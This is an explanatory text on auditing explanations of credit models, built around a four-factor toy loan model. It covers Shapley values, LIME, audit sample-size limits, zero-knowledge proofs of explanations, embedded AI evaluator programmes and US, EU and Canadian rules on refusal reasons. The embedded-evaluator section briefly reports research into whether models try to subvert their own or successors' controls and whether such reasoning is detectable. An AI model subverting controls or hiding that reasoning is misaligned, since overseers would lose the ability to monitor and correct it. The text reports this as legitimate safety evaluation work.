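Seth and colleagues' report defines faithfulness on tables as an average of absolute values, which cannot be negative, but its example output is −0.568. It defines complexity as a share between 0 and 1, but the example shows 4.0, which is probably a count of features. The printed formula for monotonicity only checks whether neighbouring columns have scores with the same sign. It never runs the model, and reordering the columns would change the result. Several of the image measures have no term for the explanation, so they would give every tool the same result. The code may well be better than the report, since the package takes its image measures from Quantus.

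The printed formula for comprehensiveness has a smaller problem. It multiplies the fall in the score by the share of features named, which would turn the loan model's 5.5 for {c, d} into 2.75. For sufficiency, the report describes high values as good, although its formula measures a loss. A team that followed the description would wrongly choose {a, c} over {c, d} as the more sufficient pair. Running a new package on the loan model first would catch all of these errors in a few minutes.

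## Auditing explanations when the provider keeps the model secret

A developer who tests an explanation can run the model and wants to know if the explanation is wrong. A refused loan applicant may also want to know, but only the lender can run the model, and the lender gains nothing from an explanation that helps the applicant complain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context, meaning that the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. Debugging is a cooperative context, as is building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. When several explanations are plausible, people who cooperate can look for the most helpful one, but in an adversarial context the provider chooses which one to give.

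### What the provider gets to choose

The provider chooses the explanation tool, its settings, the reference data and the model. A careful developer makes these choices to fit the question, but a provider such as a lender can also make them to suit its own interests. For example, a lender that would rather not discuss credit history, which tends to count against young applicants, can pick a reference applicant who also has a short history. This cuts that factor's Shapley value from 2 to 0. An applicant who receives only the Shapley values cannot tell which reference the lender used.

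The choice of model matters because models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on a diabetes dataset. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On a 20-feature dataset of German borrowers, the team found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, so a lender that has to give one reason may have over a hundred true ones to choose from. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression.

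Applicants also can't reliably spot a bad explanation by looking at it. On a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Researchers have shown that providers can deliberately make explanations misleading, but a provider that picks the most convenient of several standard explanations doesn't need to. Human experts have some incentive to be honest, because people who deal with them repeatedly may catch them giving a false reason and stop trusting them. But an applicant usually gets only one explanation and can't ask a follow-up question.

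A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing the tool, the settings and the reference in advance. The provider would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outsider could show it was wrong to pick one accurate model over another. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable where interests conflict, and that anyone who doesn't want the provider to have this discretion should insist on an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

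That conclusion is more convincing for lists of scores than for counterfactuals. The statement "You would have got the loan with low utilization" is true or false whatever the lender's motives, but the lender still chose to mention utilization instead of something else. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the explanation is true and how the provider selected it. How well the auditor can do either depends on what the provider lets them see.

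### Decisions and explanations only

Suppose a consumer group wants to check a lender's explanations but cannot run the lender's model itself. It can only collect letters from applicants, each giving the applicant's details, the lender's decision and the explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters the group would need.

They treat a local explanation as a pair: a local region, which is the set of inputs that the explanation covers, and a simple rule for predicting the decision inside that region. Anchors, a tool from LIME's inventors, returns both explicitly. With LIME and gradients, the rule is a linear formula, and the region is a neighbourhood around the input that the provider may never state. Three quantities describe such an explanation:

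- Local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule predicts the wrong decision.
- Local mass is the share of the whole population that falls in the region.
- Locality, written λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the provider gives.

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "We refuse people who have a delinquency and many recent inquiries." If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, this rule covers a quarter of the population. The loan model refuses only those who also have a short history and high utilization, so the rule is wrong for three-quarters of the people it covers. Of 100 letters, about 25 would be from people the rule covers, and about 19 of those would show that the lender had accepted them, so the group would know the explanation was false without running the model.

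A lender could lower an explanation's local loss by making the region it covers smaller. In the smallest possible region, the explanation would be "we refuse people exactly like you", which has a local loss of 0, but the applicant learns nothing from it. If the region contained everybody, the lender would need a rule as complicated as the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore don't treat any particular region size as correct.

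To audit a whole set of explanations, the group decides how much local loss it will tolerate, say 10%, and estimates what share of the explanations exceeds that. The paper's procedure splits the letters into two piles, takes explanations from the first, and tests each one on the people from the second who fall in its region. For a given level of precision, the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, because a region that contains one person in a thousand will usually contain nobody from a pile of 100 letters.

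In general, no auditing method can do much better. Any method with fewer than 1/λ letters, up to a constant factor, will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. Combining evidence from two or three people in each of many thousands of regions does not avoid this limit, because the proof uses models for which a handful of people per region give no information about how many explanations are bad.

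Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example to show how the number of features affects the size of the regions. The data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a linear rule inside a ball around that point. If the ball is large, it takes in so much of the curve that any linear rule gets at least a sixth of the cases wrong. A ball small enough to avoid this contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. The table shows what this limit would mean for a group that wanted 30 people in one region.

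| Features | Largest share that an accurate explanation can cover | Letters needed to expect 30 people in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 | 810 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About 590,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 | About 35 billion |

With 20 features, the group would need letters from several times as many people as there are on Earth.

The example is artificial, and real loan data may allow much larger regions. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions must be tiny because a heat map fits one photograph so closely that the implied formula would fail on almost any other. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns, because Anchors searches for the largest region in which its rule holds. The lower bound assumes that some features vary continuously, so it does not apply to the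 loan model.

Catching crude falsehoods may take much less data than estimating what share of explanations are bad, which is the task the theorem covers. A group that only wants to know whether the explanations are worthless on average can use any pair of letters in which one person falls in the other's region. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of letters, so if every region covers one person in 1.16 billion, about 150,000 letters should yield 20 such pairs. If the rules do no better than coin flips, about 10 of those 20 will be wrong. But this method also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 50 features, at the maximum coverage in the spheres example, finding one pair would take about 490 billion letters.

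The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values because they come with neither a region nor a rule. If anything, this makes them harder for the group to audit. If the lender discloses the applicant's score and the reference score, the group can check that the values add up to the difference between the two scores, which is 9.5. The values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 pass this check, but so would any other four numbers that add up to 9.5.

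Passing the letter test would not be enough to trust a lender either, because an explanation can predict the decisions in its region and still omit the reason the applicant would most want to challenge. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a low local loss a minimum requirement and think auditors need more access to the model.

### Choosing the questions

The next level of access lets an auditor submit hypothetical applicants and receive a decision and an explanation for each. This avoids most of the data problem, because the auditor can invent 30 applicants in a region instead of waiting for 30 real ones, provided the region is known and the invented people are realistic.

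An auditor can also check individual reasons this way. If the lender names delinquency and many inquiries as the reasons for the refusal, the auditor can remove each one and then both. From these three queries, the auditor might find that the decision reverses only when both are removed.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become redundant at this point. An examiner who suspects discrimination can run applicants of their own choosing through the model and compare refusal rates between groups. A lender has no incentive to provide an explanation that points to discrimination, so the examiner would do better to ignore the explanations.

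This is good advice for an auditor who is investigating the decisions. It doesn't help an auditor who is checking whether customers received accurate reasons, because that audit is about the explanations themselves. Even a self-serving explanation can help an auditor decide which of the many possible applicants to test first.

An auditor with query access has to trust the provider's claim that the model being queried is the one it uses to decide real applications, because no number of queries can verify this.

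### Records that let an auditor recompute an explanation

Good records can link an explanation to a particular model and calculation. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items to report with any feature attribution. Items 1 to 3 specify the question, 4 to 7 the method, and 8 to 10 the evidence. The right-hand column of this table shows the checklist filled in for the refused applicant's Shapley values.

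| Item | What to report | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, how the provider trained it, and which output the scores divide up | The loan formula, written by hand; log-odds of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling or grouping for display | Four yes-or-no factors; signed scores, not rescaled |
| 3 | The reference | An applicant with no risk factors |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the tool alters inputs | An absent factor takes the reference value, 0 |
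| 5 | The path, or how the tool selects sets of features | All 16 sets |
| 6 | Which mathematical requirements the method meets | Shapley's four requirements |
| 7 | Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation; no seed |
| 8 | The result of a scrambling test | The scores change to 0.3, 0.3, −1 and 2 under the scrambled weights |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability | Infidelity of 2 when removing one factor at a time; identical scores on every rerun |
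| 10 | Known ways in which the method can mislead here | The scores split the joint effect of history and utilization, so each understates the effect of removing that factor |

The last item takes the most thought to fill in and is probably the most useful to a reader who would otherwise see only the four scores.

Sarpong and Commey also fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 columns. They name the tool as TreeSHAP, give the output as the probability of default, and take 1,000 rows of training data as the reference. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. This is much more detail than most explanations come with, but an auditor could not recompute the scores from it. The entry doesn't identify the 1,000 rows, the model version or the software version. Sarpong and Commey describe the calculation as exact, with no sampling error, but another 1,000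 rows would give slightly different scores. The entry also omits the stability measure that item 9 requires.

The checklist is a proposal to the authors and reviewers of research papers, and nobody has adopted it as a standard. To recompute one customer's explanation, an auditor would also need the provider to keep:

- an identifier for the exact model file, such as a hash, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if anybody alters the file
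- the applicant's data as the model received them, after any cleaning or conversion
- the reference rows themselves
- the name and version of the tool, and every setting, including the defaults
- the random seed
- the explanation as the applicant received it, with the date

Leaving out any of these can invalidate the audit. For example, retraining can raise the loan model's constant enough that paying down the cards no longer reverses the refusal. The applicant's Shapley values would not show this change, because the applicant's score and the reference score rise by the same amount. An auditor who tested the lender's original advice on the new model would wrongly conclude that the lender had lied.

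Software versions matter because a changed default, like the one in SHAP's kernel explainer, can make the same code return different scores on the auditor's computer. Seeds matter for any tool that samples, because without the provider's seed the auditor has to accept any score within the sampling error. With the seed and the same software, the auditor should get the same score. The provider should also have to fix the seed before seeing the result, since trying several seeds would give it another way to choose among explanations.

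The provider writes these records, so the auditor should test them against decisions that customers received. Suppose the recorded model and the one in use agree on 94% of applicants, as the two diabetes models did. If the auditor runs the recorded model on 100 past applicants, the chance of finding no disagreement is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. This test cannot detect a substitute model that makes the same decisions for different reasons, such as one that uses the second credit bureau's delinquency record instead of the first's.

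### Proof without disclosure

An outside auditor has to run the model to recompute an explanation, and the provider may refuse to allow this. One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without disclosing the income.

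ExpProof, the system that Yadav and colleagues published in 2025, applies this to LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. For a lender, it would work as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a string that does not reveal the weights but that the lender cannot later match to different ones. The type and layout of the model are public. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
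2. The lender also commits to a secret random number.
3. The applicant submits an application along with a random number of their own. The sum of the two numbers determines which altered copies LIME will use, so neither side can steer the selection.
4. The lender runs the model and LIME, and returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

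The proof covers each stage of LIME. It shows that the altered copies came from the shared random number, that the model with the committed weights produced the outputs, that each copy got the right weight for its distance, and that the linear formula fits the results. Because the decision and the explanation come from the same committed model, the lender cannot decide with one model and explain another.

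Repeating the fitting inside the proof would take too much computation, so Yadav and colleagues verify the fitted formula instead. The lender supplies a provable lower bound on the error of any possible formula. If that bound is 10.00 and the lender's formula has an error of 10.02, its error is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible.

For standard LIME on small neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. An applicant could check one on an ordinary computer. The lender would need more computing power, but not a prohibitive amount. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals a day would keep 10 or 11 such servers busy around the clock. BorderLIME, the variant that explains the nearest case with the opposite decision, took 4.85 minutes per proof,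 compared with 1.17 for the equivalent version of LIME.

These figures come from very small models. The networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights, and the random forests had five or six trees. LIME used 300 altered copies instead of the default 5,000, so a proof for the default setting would cover about 17 times as many runs of the model. The proof system also works only with whole numbers, so the team rounded the weights to four decimal places, which reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1%.

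A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's output is faithful to the model. LIME ranks the refused applicant's factors differently with a wide neighbourhood than with a narrow one, and a lender could supply a valid proof for either ranking. If the commitment includes the settings, it stops the lender from switching neighbourhoods from one customer to the next, but the lender still chooses the neighbourhood unless a regulator does.

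The amount of computation a proof needs can influence that choice too. Yadav and colleagues recommend a version of LIME without the distance weights, because it takes less computation to prove and its formulas predicted the model's nearby decisions about as well. In their tests all the copies were close to the input, so the weights made little difference. In the loan model, dropping the weights would rank delinquency first.

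ExpProof also doesn't cover how the provider trained the model, which would take a separate proof of training. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research in this area covers proofs that a model produced a given output, and much less covers training and data preparation. More generally, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantees of cryptographic audits depend on assumptions that can fail in practice.

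Proofs of outputs have since been produced for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on a single graphics processor. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead.

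FlashProve can prove which model produced a response, but not that any explanation of the response is right. If a model writes out its reasoning, a proof could establish that the committed model wrote it, but the reasoning might still leave out what influenced the answer. Proving a computed explanation would take far more computation. FeatureSHAP, for example, can need 256 runs of the model for a prompt with eight segments, and proving all of them at FlashProve's overhead would take roughly 18,000 to 24,000 times as much computation as the original answer.

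### Full access

An auditor who has the weights can run tests that outsiders normally can't, such as scrambling the weights and rerunning the explanation tool. With a language model, the auditor can also read activations and change them to see the effect. With the loan model, the auditor can find the joint effect of history and utilization by reading the formula instead of running several well-chosen queries.

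Bordt and colleagues consider an even more open arrangement, in which the examiner also gets the source code and training data. The examiner could then check that the provider implemented the explanation tool properly, retrain the model with different settings and generate other explanations. They argue that even this examiner could not call an explanation incorrect if it is consistent with the model, because several explanations can be equally defensible. But the examiner could report how much the reasons depend on the provider's choices. If delinquency came first under every reasonable setting, the provider's discretion would hardly matter. In the loan model, the order of the reasons changes, and an applicant would benefit from knowing that.

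An auditor needs internal documents and conversations with staff to learn why the provider chose a particular explanation, because the weights and code don't show this. An auditor at a lender might learn, for example, that the team had compared three references and kept the one under which credit history scored 0.

AI companies began to offer access of this kind in late 2026. Their programmes assess the risks of AI models and do not audit explanations for customers, but the terms show what staff-like access can involve. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and has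 them publish their evidence and conclusions. Among other things, it requires evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and to hold no equity in the company.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but EconoTimes notes that the company can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

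OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Its protocol covers the scope of each assessment, a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. One question was whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which affects how far developers can rely on a model's written reasoning.

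Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

The main argument for auditors working inside a company is that those who see only the finished product arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm through internal use before release. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo Research sells its services as an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but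 the argument also applies to explanations. If loan officers overrule a lender's model but the letters to applicants still give the model's reasons, a faithful explanation of the model is of little use, and only somebody inside the lender is likely to notice the mismatch.

Auditors with more access may still be unable to publish their evidence. In November, METR published its first results under the new arrangement, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence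 it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

An auditor of a lender's explanations would need the same right to say what is being kept confidential. A lender could reasonably keep its reference data confidential, and if the auditor could not say so, readers would not know that the verdict depended on data they could not examine.

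## Auditing the reasons given for refusing a loan

An auditor with full access to a lender's model and records still needs a standard for judging the lender's explanations. For refused loans, US and EU law both provide part of that standard by requiring the reasons given to be true. But a refusal can have more true reasons than fit in a letter, and the law provides much less guidance on which to include.

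### US law requires accurate reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the lender's principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring model may name only factors that the model scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant will find it puzzling.

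This makes faithfulness a legal requirement. "Insufficient income" might sound like a sensible reason for refusing the applicant with all four risk factors, but it would break the rule because the loan model doesn't use income. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough either, according to the passage of Regulation B quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

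A lender's refusal letter need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

Some lenders combine a model with a person's judgement, and the reasons they give for refusing a loan must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the model's test and a loan officer then refuses the loan, a letter giving the model's reasons is wrong, even if it describes the model accurately. The auditor therefore has to establish which stage led to the refusal before testing any explanation of it.

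The CFPB later explained how these rules apply to complex models. Under its *Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by arguing that its model was too opaque. The CFPB warned in an endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate their accuracy. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on a sample form. For example, if a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

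The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders lost the explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations, but their duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, not from the circulars. The rule against ticking the closest box comes from the regulation's guidance on its sample forms, which also predates the circulars.

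In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, strongly opposes the change, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notice rules among the parts that did not change. The amendments took effect on July 21, and opponents have asked a federal court to overturn them.

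The notice duty was partly meant to prevent discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to 1976 amendments, when Congress reasoned that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones, because a lender could otherwise refuse someone over a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason instead.

Colorado will soon give applicants access to the data as well. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant can then find a wrong entry even if the refusal letter doesn't mention it. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and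 Debt Collection* (2026).

### The EU, Canada and voluntary standards

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case on credit scores, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian court found the firm had not given CK the information the GDPR requires, and that the question of what the firm had to tell her went to the EU's Court of Justice.

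On February 27, 2025, the Court ruled that the company must explain to the person, in terms they can understand, the method it actually used and what it did with their data. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual such as "With low utilization, we would have accepted you" fits this suggestion better than a list of Shapley values, which don't give the effect of a change. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

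The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the system's developer to give the organizations that use it enough information to interpret its output. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the organization that made them for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the 2024 text, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027, so auditors need to check the amended timetable before relying on either article.

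Canada regulates how banks manage their models. Guideline E-23, from the federal banking regulator OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers documentation, independent review and monitoring throughout a model's life. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. The guideline does not give refused applicants a right to reasons. A bank could document every setting of its explanation tool and still send letters that give misleading reasons, although a competent reviewer should notice.

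Two voluntary documents are also relevant. Phillips and colleagues wrote four principles for the US standards institute NIST, under which a system should give explanations, make them meaningful to their audience, make them accurate, and operate only within the limits of its design. The accuracy principle essentially requires faithfulness, but the principles set no pass mark. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes objectives and methods for explainability. It can help an auditor plan tests, but following it does not show that any particular explanation is faithful.

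| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Does it test faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors scored | Yes, but the lender chooses how to select the reasons |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | An understandable account of the procedure actually applied | Yes, but with no set measure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | By implication, with no set measure |
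| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for organizations that use the system | Mostly documentation |
| Colorado's law | Disclosure of AI use, access to the data and a way to correct them | No, it concerns the inputs |
| OSFI E-23 | Sound management of models | Mostly documentation and review |
| NIST's four principles | Accuracy, among other things | In principle, but they are voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Objectives and methods for explainability | No, it helps with planning |

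None of these specifies which measure of faithfulness an auditor should use. The US official interpretation comes closest, because it describes two acceptable ways to select reasons.

### How the Wells Fargo procedure selects reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a full procedure for finding the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. The procedure works as follows:

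1. Group closely related inputs into factors that make sense to an applicant.
2. Choose an approved reference.
3. Take the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default.
4. Divide it among the factors with Shapley values, switching each factor from the reference's values to the applicant's.
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues tested this on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, each described by ten inputs. They used a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a letter might have to give a reason that defies common sense. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. On new data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained one.

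One refused applicant in the test had a predicted default risk of 85.8%. This table shows the applicant's largest shares before and after grouping.

| Input | Share of the log-odds gap | Share after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days past due | 1.85 | 4.48 for all three past-due inputs |
| Amount past due | 1.71 | |
| Accounts 60 days past due | 0.98 | |
| Length of credit history | 1.57 | 1.79 |

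Without grouping, a letter with two reasons would report missed payments twice and leave out credit history. With grouping, it would name both.

The group's share of 4.48 is less than the sum of its three parts, 4.55, so a lender can't always get a group's share by adding up standard SHAP values. Suppose three inputs must occur together to add 4 points to the log-odds. Each gets 1.33. If two of them form a group, the group and the remaining input get 2 each, although the group's two inputs got a total of 2.67 when treated separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about TreeSHAP, and adds that a group's share doesn't identify which input the letter should name. For example, a large share for "revolving credit" could come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. The auditor has to examine the group's individual inputs,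 because a vague reason can break the law even if the arithmetic is right.

### Checking one refusal letter

Suppose the lender applies this procedure to the loan model, s = −6 + 4ab + 3c + 2.5d, where a is a short history, b high utilization, c a past delinquency and d many inquiries. The reference is an applicant with no risk factors. The refused applicant has all four and scores 3.5, so the Shapley values for a, b, c and d are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The lender's letter gives two reasons, a past delinquency and many recent inquiries.

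The auditor first confirms that the model made the decision, that the lender's records belong to that model, and that the cut-off was 0. Next, the auditor checks that the model used both named factors. Removing the delinquency lowers the score by 3, and removing the inquiries lowers it by 2.5, so both reasons are true. Finally, the auditor recomputes the Shapley values and gets the same numbers as the lender.

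The letter has passed every check so far, but it omits utilization and history, the two most consequential factors. Correcting either one alone would reverse the refusal, while correcting delinquency or inquiries alone would not. Shanklin and colleagues use a case like this to show that Shapley values can rank the factors with the largest individual effects low.

The reversal also depends on the cut-off, which the example does not specify. The cut-off must be at least −0.5 and below 0.5 for correcting utilization alone to reverse the refusal while correcting delinquency and inquiries does not. With a stricter cut-off of −1, no single correction would be enough. An auditor who has the scores but not the cut-off cannot tell which corrections would have changed the decision.

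One letter is also a poor sample. The loan model refuses three of its 16 kinds of applicant. The other two refused kinds have three risk factors each, and correcting any one of the three is enough for approval. An auditor who checked only their letters would never see a letter where correcting a single named factor leaves the refusal in place.

### The case for each ranking

The lender can defend the letter by noting that Shapley values count the joint effect of history and utilization only once. The effects of the four single corrections add up to 13.5, but the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference. If "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of that gap, delinquency and inquiries come first. Correcting both would also lower the score to −2, which leaves a larger margin than correcting utilization would.

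But the letter doesn't tell the applicant that its reasons are shares of a gap, and Regulation B doesn't require lenders to rank reasons that way. The letter is also supposed to help people correct errors and improve their applications. If a clerk typed 90% instead of 9% for utilization, the lender should have accepted the applicant, but a letter that mentions only delinquency and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check the utilization figure. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one serves this purpose better.

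That ranking fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the loan model instead added 4 points in total for a short history, high utilization, or both. Correcting only one of them would leave the penalty in place for an applicant with both.

| What the applicant corrects | Score if both factors are needed | Score if either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| History | −0.5 (accept) | 3.5 (refuse) |
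| Utilization | −0.5 (accept) | 3.5 (refuse) |
| History and utilization | −0.5 (accept) | −0.5 (accept) |
| Delinquency | 0.5 (refuse) | 0.5 (refuse) |
| Inquiries | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |
| Delinquency and inquiries | −2 (accept) | −2 (accept) |

In the second model, testing one factor at a time gives history and utilization an effect of 0. A letter based on that test would omit them, even though together they add 4 points and correcting both reverses the refusal. Shapley values do better here because they give each of these two factors 2. But the four Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from them whether correcting utilization alone would help. The auditor should therefore test pairs of factors as well as single ones. This takes six extra runs with four factors but 435 with 30, and some penalties may depend on three or more factors.

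A lender might offer a good score on a faithfulness measure as independent support for its letter. Shanklin and colleagues show that this can be circular. They rewrite the Wells Fargo ranking as the measure

faithfulness of a letter = correlation between s(x) − s(x without D) and the share of the letter's factors in D

where s is the model's score, x is the applicant, and D is a set of factors that the auditor replaces with the reference's values. The correlation runs over all the possible sets except the empty one and the full one, and each set counts with KernelSHAP's weight. For letters of a fixed length, this measure always ranks first the letter whose factors have the highest average Shapley value.

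On the loan model, the letter that names delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69, one that names utilization and delinquency scores 0.60, and one that names history and utilization scores 0.43. The lender could truthfully report that its letter is the most faithful two-reason letter on this measure. But this only restates the Shapley ranking, so it doesn't help decide whether that ranking is the right one for a refusal letter.

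### Choosing the reference

The lender's reference has no risk factors, which makes it the strongest possible applicant. Nair and colleagues describe such references as common practice, but suggest that medians or other percentiles may be more reasonable. In their example, they set every input to its 75th percentile, and the resulting reference had a default risk of 1.6%. The model refused applicants with a risk above 25%.

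One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, just above the approval cutoff. On the log-odds scale, the applicant was at −0.88, the cutoff at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The procedure divided up the whole gap between the applicant and the reference, but about 93% of that gap lay beyond the cutoff, where the model approves everyone. The applicant needed to improve by only 0.22 to get the card, but most of the explanation concerned how an approved applicant could have been even safer.

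A reference near the approval line is easier to justify, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. Shanklin and colleagues add that it shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying. It also matches the first of two methods for selecting reasons in the CFPB's official interpretation. That method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, while the second uses the average among all applicants.

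Both methods assume a scorecard where each factor has its own points. On such a scorecard, averaging the Shapley values over the people in the comparison group gives exactly the differences the CFPB describes. The same average extends the methods to the loan model, which doesn't give history and utilization separate points. The table assumes that every kind of applicant in a group is equally common, except in the last row, where each risk factor independently affects one applicant in five.

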